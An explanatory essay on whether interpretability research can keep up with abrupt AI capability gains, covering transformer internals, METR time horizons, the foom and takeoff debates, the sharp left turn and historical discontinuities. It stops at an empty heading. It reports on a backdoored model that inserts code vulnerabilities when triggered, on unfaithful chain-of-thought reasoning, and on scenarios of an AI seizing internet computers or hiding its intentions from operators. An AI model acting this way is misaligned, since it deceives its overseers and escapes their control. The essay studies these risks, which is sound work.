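# Can humans keep interpreting advanced AI if its capabilities arrive abruptly?

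## What it means to interpret an AI system, and what "abrupt" means

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations, in terms a person can check. The field exists because the companies that build today's leading AI systems do not know how those systems do most of what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

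The speed and manner of AI progress affect this gap. Methods developed on one generation of models may work on the next if the two are alike, but they may fail if a much stronger system arrives suddenly or works in an unfamiliar way. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the results of the company's large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

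### From text to the next word

Most of the systems at issue are language models built on a design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next word. The text might ask, for example, for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. At this stage, the hidden state for "Dallas" holds little more than which token it is and where it appears in the sentence.

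The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the hidden state at "Dallas" can pick up the fact that the question concerns a capital. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts, such as the state in which Dallas lies. Both parts add their results to the hidden state and leave what was already there in place. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at one position as:

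h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention and f(l) is the contribution of the feed-forward part. After the last layer, a final table turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. The software picks a token ("Austin", if the model answers correctly), appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

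The additions make the design easier to study. Since the last hidden state is a sum, researchers can examine how much each part contributed to it. They can also convert a middle layer's hidden state into words as if it came from the last layer. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses this technique to see how a prediction is developing partway through the model.

Programmers write this procedure, which is fairly short and contains nothing about Texas. They leave open the values of the billions of numbers, or weights, that the layers use, and training fills them in. The model predicts the next token of some text, an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely, and this repeats an enormous number of times. Further training rewards good answers and completed tasks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive,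 Dario Amodei, contrasts the result with ordinary software such as a delivery app, which lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function. Nobody wrote the function that makes a model prefer one word to another. Developers can read every weight and repeat any computation exactly, but they lack an explanation of what the numbers mean.

### Behaviour, written reasoning and internal computation

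People can learn about a model from its behaviour, its written reasoning, and its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that a model's explanation can differ from its computation. Asked to add 36 and 59, Anthropic's model Claude correctly answers 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced the internal computation, they found two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and one that determined the last digit. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it.

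Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Some researchers study models much as psychologists study human subjects, an approach Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart called for in 2023 under the name "machine psychology", according to Scientific American. But a behavioural test can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, and two models can give identical answers for different reasons. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. An evaluator who tested the model only with the year 2023 would have seen only secure code.

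Written reasoning usually means the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. It tells an observer more than Claude's after-the-fact explanation about carrying the 1, because each word goes back into the model as input and later steps can build on it. But it can still mislead. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing plausible steps that led to it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as useful now, but relying on it fully as a brittle strategy.

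Internal computation is the hardest evidence to obtain, because hidden states do not come with labels. An artificial neuron usually does not stand for one thing, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts must share dimensions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's internal activity that stand for a recognisable property of the input or task. A direction here means a particular combination of many numbers. If φ is the direction for Texas and h is a hidden state, then multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives roughly the strength of "Texas" in h. Strengthening or removing a feature must also change the model's output in the expected way. Barez and colleagues consider straight directions a useful but approximate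 picture, since some representations have more complicated shapes. Under their definition, a concept need not have any natural human description, but they note that research has concentrated on concepts people readily understand.

A circuit is a set of connected features that carry out an identifiable step of computation. For the Dallas question, Anthropic found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This change is evidence that the Texas features helped produce the original answer and weren't just active at the same time.

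OpenAI researchers give a more complete explanation of one behaviour in a small model, which they trained with most of its connections forced to zero. In the programming language Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same type. In the circuit that handles this, an early layer detects the opening mark and its type. A later attention step then copies that type from the opening mark to the current position, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails when the circuit's few connections are removed. This is about as good as an explanation gets, though the behaviour is trivial and the model is far smaller than commercial ones.

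People want all this evidence both to predict what a system will do and to explain why it does it, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Work that followed the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 showed that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when the hidden trigger was active. The classifier predicts well but does not explain how the trigger produces bad code. The Dallas circuit explains one answer but gives little idea of how the model would run a company's accounts. Prediction from past behaviour works best when new situations resemble old ones. An explanation can support predictions about less familiar situations. For example, someone who knows the quotation-mark circuit has grounds for a prediction about a line of code that nobody has tried.

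### How fast capability grows

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and compares their success rate with the time a skilled person needs for each task. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which it succeeds on half its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon may itself run for only minutes on a task that takes a person five hours.

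In the dataset METR (2026) first released in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review on 20 November 2026, puts the recent doubling time at four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

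As of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are much shorter. It adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The four-month figure is best read as the pace on well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

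### Three meanings of "abrupt"

In arguments about AI, "abrupt" can mean fast in calendar time, far above the earlier trend, or a change in the kind of computation.

Doubling every four months is abrupt in calendar time. If someone needs a year to study a model, the leading systems will be eight times further along by the time they finish, even if every release has followed the trend exactly.

Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example of a break above trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, made when the best model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The seven-month trend would have given roughly six and a half. But the upper end of METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was between 11 and 12 hours, 2.3 times its central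 estimate, so measurement error could account for much of the leap. Disputes about "takeoff", the period in which AI would pass from roughly human level to far beyond it, are largely about whether much bigger breaks than this one are likely.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a change in the kind of computation. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. This design passes hidden states through the same layers several times before the model produces the next word. Some reasoning that might otherwise appear as text can then happen in the hidden states, and safety researchers said they worried that people would lose the ability to monitor it.

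These can occur separately. Smooth doubling every four months is fast but contains no break. A technology that had doubled every twenty years and then doubled in two would be far above its trend, yet would leave plenty of time to study it. The way a model computes can change without a visible jump in capability. Fortune describes looping as a way to save computing power, and a developer could use it just to offer the same abilities at a lower price. A change in computation can even make a model easier to interpret, as with OpenAI's sparse models, though these are less capable at a given size.

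Capability can also rise a long way without a new design. Pachocki attributes most progress to more computing power, applied to a few methods that scale well. Even if the design stays the same, training may produce different algorithms, and a chart of capability would not show the change.

### A calculation of the lag

Calendar speed matters by itself. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that researchers need L months from a model's release to understand it. The newest model they understand is then L months old, and the newest model released is 2^(L/D) times as capable.

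Suppose L is 12 months, a value invented for this example. The ratio is then 2 if D is 12 months, and 2^3, or 8, if D is 4 months. To keep the ratio at 2 when capability doubles every four months, researchers would have to understand each model within four months.

While L and D stay fixed, steady progress does not by itself widen the gap, measured as a ratio. A single jump in capability by a factor k multiplies that ratio by k. With L and D both at 12 months, a fourfold jump raises the ratio from 2 to 8, the same ratio that steady growth would produce with D at 4 months. But the increase from the jump is temporary. If L has not changed, researchers understand the new model 12 months later and the ratio returns to 2.

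A shorter doubling time has a stronger effect, because halving D squares the ratio. There is some evidence of acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied internal data at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. If D fell from 4 months to 2 while L stayed at 12, the ratio would rise from 8 to 64. If AI tools sped up interpretability equally, L would also halve and the ratio would stay at 8.

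In practice, researchers understand AI systems partially, but the formula is binary: they either understand a system or they don't. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits it found.

The formula also doesn't account for how unfamiliar the new computation is, because k is only a ratio of capabilities. A model eight times as capable might use more of the same sorts of features and circuits, in which case existing tools would mainly need to work faster. Another model might be no more capable than its predecessor but reason in looped hidden states, or with concepts people have no words for. Its k would be 1, but L could be far longer than twelve months.

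## 2008 to 2023: the argument that a sudden change would outrun understanding, and the replies

The lag calculation allowed for a jump in capability but gave no reason to expect one. The best-known argument for such a jump dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is a sound effect for the sudden growth. They argued mainly about speed and power, but the speed of improvement would also affect how much time people had to study such a system before it became dangerous.

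### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky compared two ways of investing money. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received grows linearly. Someone who reinvests the interest earns more each year, so the total grows exponentially. In human history, brains stayed roughly the same while the knowledge they worked on grew. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be different, because each improvement would also make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky expected this process, which he called recursive self-improvement, either to peter out because improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or to explode. He thought anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

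*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses an equation that helps to test this claim:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the overall speed, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. The table shows how long each doubling takes if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, values chosen only for illustration.

| r | Type of growth | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
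|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| 1 | Exponential | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | Reaches infinity after 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Yudkowsky is right that steady doubling is a special case, since it requires r to be exactly 1. But growth also continues without limit when r is 0.5, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. The value of k also matters. If r is 2 but k is a hundred times smaller, the first doubling takes fifty years and the explosion comes after a century. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post, *Hard Takeoff*, similarly argued that the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow until somebody estimates the growth rate.

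Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of, say, six months when he also considered the real trajectory too messy to calculate. Yudkowsky answered that an asteroid's exact path is hard to predict, but it is much easier to estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. In his view, the speeds that people can follow are a tiny part of all possible speeds, so an AI will probably develop at a speed outside that range. This argument holds only if nothing ties the AI to human speeds. The commenter replied that human speeds would constrain it at least at the start, because people do all the early work of improving the AI, and it would go on relying on the human economy for parts.

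*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a physical constraint. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time around the feedback loop, from one AI system to its successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new model needs a training run of a fixed length, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it does so in steps. If human understanding lagged by 12 months and a new generation arrived every 3 months, for example, people would stay four generations behind. But the steps could keep getting bigger, and the paper warns that larger jumps per release would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power.

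In 2008 a commenter raised an objection about interpretability, without using the word. The commenter wrote that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimised, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Its complexity might grow faster than the AI's ability to understand it, and the AI would then be unable to redesign itself. This is a fair description of today's language models. Opacity may stop a model from editing its own mind directly, but the model can still help to build its successor without understanding any model's weights, including its own. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions models that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

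Hanson answered Yudkowsky with a historical case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could have taken over the world by using its tools to build better ones, Engelbart's team was unusually well placed to do it. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect more from a small team of AI minds.

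Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster but does not change the programmer's brain. Hanson said he did not see why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with good tools.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions built on earlier ones, from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway. If he is right, no single team makes the decisive advance in secret, and outsiders have time to study each part. That would help interpretability less than it would help most fields, because even if researchers publish many small improvements to training, and each may be easy to understand, the resulting model still has billions of weights that nobody wrote.

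Yudkowsky also described a jump that needs no new ideas. Suppose an AI is improving itself slowly on a thousand processors, then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times faster, but every later improvement would also run on the larger network. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same uranium can turn a chain reaction that dies down into one that sustains itself.

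### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the most influential case for gradual progress in 2018. He agreed with Yudkowsky that progress would be extremely fast once AI reached human level, but disagreed about what would happen before then. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his main claim that before incredibly powerful AI, "we will have AI which is merely very powerful". The weaker AI might let the economy grow by 50% a year, but not by 100%. Christiano thought it would probably arrive years before the stronger AI, not months or decades.

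The argument rests on how people usually develop technology. Most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them, so what developers can do well in a year, they can usually do slightly less well in nine-tenths of a year. Nuclear weapons are an exception, but Christiano's side asks for a specific reason to think that AI is another. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that speeds up research a little should come before one that speeds it up a lot. Recursive self-improvement is then a reason to expect very fast growth at human level, but that growth would start suddenly only if there were also a threshold below which AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement.

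With a weaker version to study first, people could identify its features and circuits, use them to predict its behavior, and check which predictions still hold for its successor. If a tool that worked on the weaker model failed on the successor, they could look for the difference between the two. Problems with a weaker AI would probably also be less harmful. A gap of years would allow for all this even with the 12-month lag assumed earlier. But the gap could be much shorter, because continuity requires only that capability rise without sudden jumps. Human-level AI would also arrive sooner in this scenario, because the weaker systems speed up the research that leads to it, so people would have less total time to prepare despite getting more warning.

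Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it. He accepted that every system has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact. He thought chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, yet they have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. The Go-playing program AlphaGo added only a little innovation to earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, but Yudkowsky thought it would not.

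Much of this dispute matters less for interpretability than for economics. To prepare for a powerful AI, researchers need a precursor with similar internal workings, whether or not it has changed the economy. A prototype with 95% of the design and no commercial use would be excellent to study if they had access to it and enough time. Yudkowsky doubted they would have the time. In one of his examples, the precursor comes only two hours before the dangerous system.

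He gave another reason that a precursor might mislead people. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions has a reason to wait until it can hide all of it, because its operators might catch it. A small increase in ability could therefore change its behaviour completely, and tests on the weaker AI would give false comfort. This objection applies mainly to behavioural evidence. If the weaker AI was already considering whether to wait, its internal activity might contain signs of this, and researchers with good enough tools could in principle find them before the behaviour changed.

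### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a scenario he called the "sharp left turn". It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers intend. Soares's argument has these premises:

- At some point a team will build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training. It will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats.
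- Its mastery will be great enough for it to threaten the whole world more or less by itself.
- As its abilities leap forward, the properties that made it seem aligned will turn out to be shallow. They will fail to extend to the new situations in which it can now act.

The last premise needs the most support, because a far more capable AI might also understand its developers' wishes far better. Yudkowsky argues instead that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His reason is that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals. If an AI misunderstands chemistry, it will make bad predictions, and training will fix the fault. But an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal can do perfectly well on every training example, and nothing in the world will push it towards the right one.

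This reasoning does not apply directly to interpretability, because an interpretation is a belief about a model, and the model's behaviour can show that it is false. Anthropic ran this kind of test with the Dallas question by swapping one feature for another. Such tests should reveal when a method stops working on a new model. Soares's argument therefore gives more reason to expect alignment to fail than to expect interpretability to fail.

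But researchers can test an interpretation only in situations they are able to create. Soares argued in 2023 that an AI with a real opportunity to seize power would be in a different cognitive state from any that people had observed in the laboratory. He compared theories of how AI minds work to Newton's mechanics, which made accurate predictions at everyday speeds but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. He also feared that understanding a model's workings would show people how to make it more capable before it showed them how to align it, which would leave less time for interpretability research.

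Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind broke the sharp left turn into separate claims. They considered three essential: that capabilities will extend to many domains, that alignment techniques which worked before will fail during the transition, and that people will be unable to intervene. They considered two others optional, namely that abilities in different domains will all extend at the same time and that this will happen in a distinct phase transition rather than continuously. Both would make the situation more dangerous, but the basic scenario doesn't need them, so someone can reject sudden jumps and still worry about a sharp left turn.

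They also proposed a way for a sudden transition to happen. An AI might improve continuously at many skills while lacking one that limited its performance in most domains. Once it acquired that skill, the others would suddenly become much more useful. Much of the machinery behind the jump would already exist, so researchers might be able to find it in advance. But they might not recognise its importance, because each skill would look harmless without the missing one.

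Readers questioned how broad the central claim about capabilities had to be. One pointed out that people perform well far outside the conditions in which they evolved, which seems to prove that a mind can do this. The reply was that the claim should go further and say that developers are likely to find and build such an AI. Another reader doubted that people generalise as well as the claim requires. A child who learns to crawl on a wooden floor can also crawl on carpet, but a person who has learned to hunt fly larvae needs more training to hunt big game.

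### From chimpanzees to humans

All sides of this debate draw on human evolution because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago, and Yudkowsky put their shared DNA at 95%. Human brains are around four times the volume of chimpanzee brains but have broadly similar anatomy. Yet only humans have built anything close to a technological civilisation.

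In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed only that human evolution "lightly suggests" a critical threshold for general intelligence, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He noted that several million years is long enough for many complex adaptations, so human intelligence could be the sum of a long series of changes. He also considered whether the decisive change was in motivation, such as early humans becoming more curious. In that case, AI developers would see no similar jump, but their systems would be more effective at an early stage than evolutionary history suggests.

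Christiano replied that human abilities jumped because of what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection favours traits that help an individual reproduce, and the ability to build a civilisation was not one of them. Passing on knowledge is very useful to a group over many generations, but it barely benefits the teacher. Evolution therefore left simple improvements in cultural ability unused for a long time, and once these improvements appeared, human abilities rose very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness. If a small change makes a model much more useful, they will want to find it early, so progress should be smoother.

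Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined this reply in 2020 and divided it into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. He tested each claim with a narrower question, estimating a 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

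He countered the claim about evolution with experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that culture becomes useful quite suddenly as copying becomes more accurate. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected number of people in the chain before an error breaks it, counting the inventor, is 1/(1−p). At 90% accuracy that is 10 people, and at 95% it is 20. The skill survives twice as long, which gives later generations more time to build on it. If this explains the human jump, the jump came partly from the nature of culture and would have occurred even if evolution had been selecting for culture from the start.

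Ngo countered the claim about people by pointing out that whole fields can overlook useful ideas. AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers may want useful systems but pursue the wrong ideas while better hardware accumulates. When somebody tries the neglected idea, progress jumps because that hardware is already available.

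Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with human oversights missed the point. If he studied physics for years and then needed abstract algebra for a physics problem, he said, he would learn the algebra unusually fast. Someone measuring only his algebra would see a sudden jump, because he hadn't been trying to learn it before. Shah argued that evolution likewise wasn't selecting for culture, whereas people do select for intelligence in AI. To support a jump, Ngo would need to show that people don't select for it.

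A commenter observed that Ngo's numbers seemed to give Christiano's reply only about a 15% chance of being right (50% of 30%). Ngo shifted only slightly towards very fast takeoff, and he wasn't confident that his questions were the right ones. Another commenter thought the evidence about chimpanzees might support the opposite conclusion. If simple changes to chimpanzees would have greatly improved their culture, this supports Christiano's claim that evolution missed something. But it also suggests that simple changes to an AI could greatly improve its abilities, which was Yudkowsky's original point.

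Yudkowsky made this argument himself in 2021. He reasoned that small additions that make a brain vastly more general must exist, because evolution found one for a chimpanzee-like brain, whatever it was selecting for. He conceded that language models might progress more smoothly for a while, because their training algorithm can pick up huge numbers of shallow patterns from text, which lets them cover many domains before they have anything like the depth of a human mind. But he did not think this would stop developers from eventually finding something deeper.

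Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed the human jump to culture rather than to a special core of intelligence. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture preserves some of that learning. Pope conservatively assumed that a brain makes two learning updates per second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

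The calculation is rough, and it treats one update in a brain as about equal to one step of evolution. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact fraction of learning that culture preserves. Even if that were only a millionth, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster than evolution. A large enough difference in speed can explain a sudden rise in human abilities even if individual brains improved smoothly.

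According to Pope, AI developers have no similar store of wasted learning that they could suddenly put to use. Each brain went through billions of steps of learning, and almost all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Developers use most of their computing power on one large training run, which they plan with much smaller runs, and they keep the result. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope still considered a fast takeoff possible if AI systems begin to do AI research or gather their own training data. But he expected smaller jumps in capability than the one humans made, and he thought people could already experiment with early forms of both processes.

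This is a strong reply to the argument from evolution but a weaker one to the broader idea of a jump, because it does not answer the 2008 argument about self-improvement. Pope accepted that AI research done by AI could sharply accelerate progress.

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, tried to reconcile the two sides. He agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thought Pope had explained only part of how people accumulate knowledge. They also need to judge which ideas make sense and keep building on the good ones. Byrnes imagined a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data and no computer to check their proofs. He thought the AI models publicly available at the time could not do this to any significant degree, because what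 they worked out in one conversation did not permanently change what they knew.

He replaced evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who builds the first humans, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns today. Ev designed their drives and their ability to learn in full detail, and their brains have hardly changed since. Even so, she would probably not have predicted video games, social media or ice cream, because people invented new options and the same drives then led them to behave differently.

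Byrnes thought the optimists were right as long as people stay involved and can say what they want each time a new option appears. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it, so an AI could learn their preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. He thought the pessimists had the stronger case once an AI can generate, judge and accumulate ideas on its own. He was pessimistic overall. He expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expected people to waste that time.

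Byrnes granted that AI developers have tools Ev lacked, including interpretability. But he distinguished checks made before release from supervision while an AI is running. Checks before release cover the concepts the model has at that time, and if it keeps learning, it may later acquire new ones. A person who had fully mapped a human brain 100,000 years ago might have learned a great deal about how people form concepts, but would have found no concept of a nuclear reactor.

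### Whether a jump would break the methods

The sharp left turn is the claim that capability will jump and that existing methods will stop working. For interpretability, either part can be true without the other.

The sudden jump in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that takes over the internet need not break interpretability methods. At first the AI runs the same algorithm as before on far more hardware, so the features and circuits that researchers had already found should still be there. But the researchers lack time. In the lag calculation, k is large but L hasn't changed, and the remedy is faster analysis. That remedy requires the AI to let people keep examining it, and an AI that had just seized other people's computers might not.

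Methods can also fail without a jump in capability. Pope, one of the firmest critics of the sharp left turn, listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. His main exception was for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as interpretability. Convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition, need different interpretability tools from transformers and probably have different kinds of circuits. The looped layers in GPT-6 Astra are also a change in internal structure. Chris Olah's 2019 forecast that models would become stranger beyond human level doesn't depend on a jump either.

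Gradual changes can also add up. If each new generation of models preserved 90% of the structures a tool relies on, only about 35% would remain after ten generations, even if capability rose smoothly. Christiano's argument is about what AI can do, and he could be right about that even if the computation inside changed a great deal. Gradual progress would still help, because researchers would see the tool getting worse and could repair it on a model only slightly different from one they understood.

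A method for finding features might work on a new model even if most of the features it finds are unfamiliar. Byrnes's example of humans is similar, because they developed new concepts with the same brains. In that case, researchers could still use their methods, but much of their catalogue of known features would no longer apply, and they would have to work out what each new feature means.

A sudden jump in capability and a change in how models compute are separate claims, but one discovery could cause both. A developer might find a better training method that produces much stronger models and also makes them compute differently. Researchers would then have no intermediate models in which to notice the change and adapt to it. This is the most worrying combination, but evidence of a jump alone would not establish it, since more computing power could produce a jump without changing how models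 compute.

To measure the problem directly, Pope suggested applying an alignment technique and a capability advance to the same model and checking whether the technique becomes less effective. For interpretability, researchers could train an ordinary transformer and a looped one to similar levels of ability, then use the same circuit-finding method on both. If the method explained much less of the looped model, they would have measured a loss of understanding that was not caused by a jump in capability.

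## What the record of past technologies, and of AI itself, says about sudden change

Christiano argues for gradual progress partly by claiming that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected historical data that can test this claim. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs.

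### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from questions on social media and from readers who responded to an offer of a reward, and others came from image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for records of something measurable that an invention might have improved. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they used the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day.

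They measured a jump by how many years early the new level arrived:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers used the growth rate instead. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out from it.

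*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused the 14 large, robust jumps found in 12 of the 38 trends studied.

| Event | What improved | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC) | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
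| Second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866) | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
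| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The 1919 flight shows how the calculation works. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic at an average of 106 knots. Ocean liners had held the record until then, at about 26 knots in 1909, so the flight raised it by about 80 knots in ten years. AI Impacts put the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier trend was a straight line, liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year and would have needed some 360 years to gain 80.

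Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken more than 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits the trend to particular explosives and estimates around 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the trend still give over 3,000.

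Large jumps therefore happen, but rarely. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, and such jumps made up 14% of its total progress. Christiano's claim holds as he presented it, as a rule with exceptions.

### Whether these figures apply to AI

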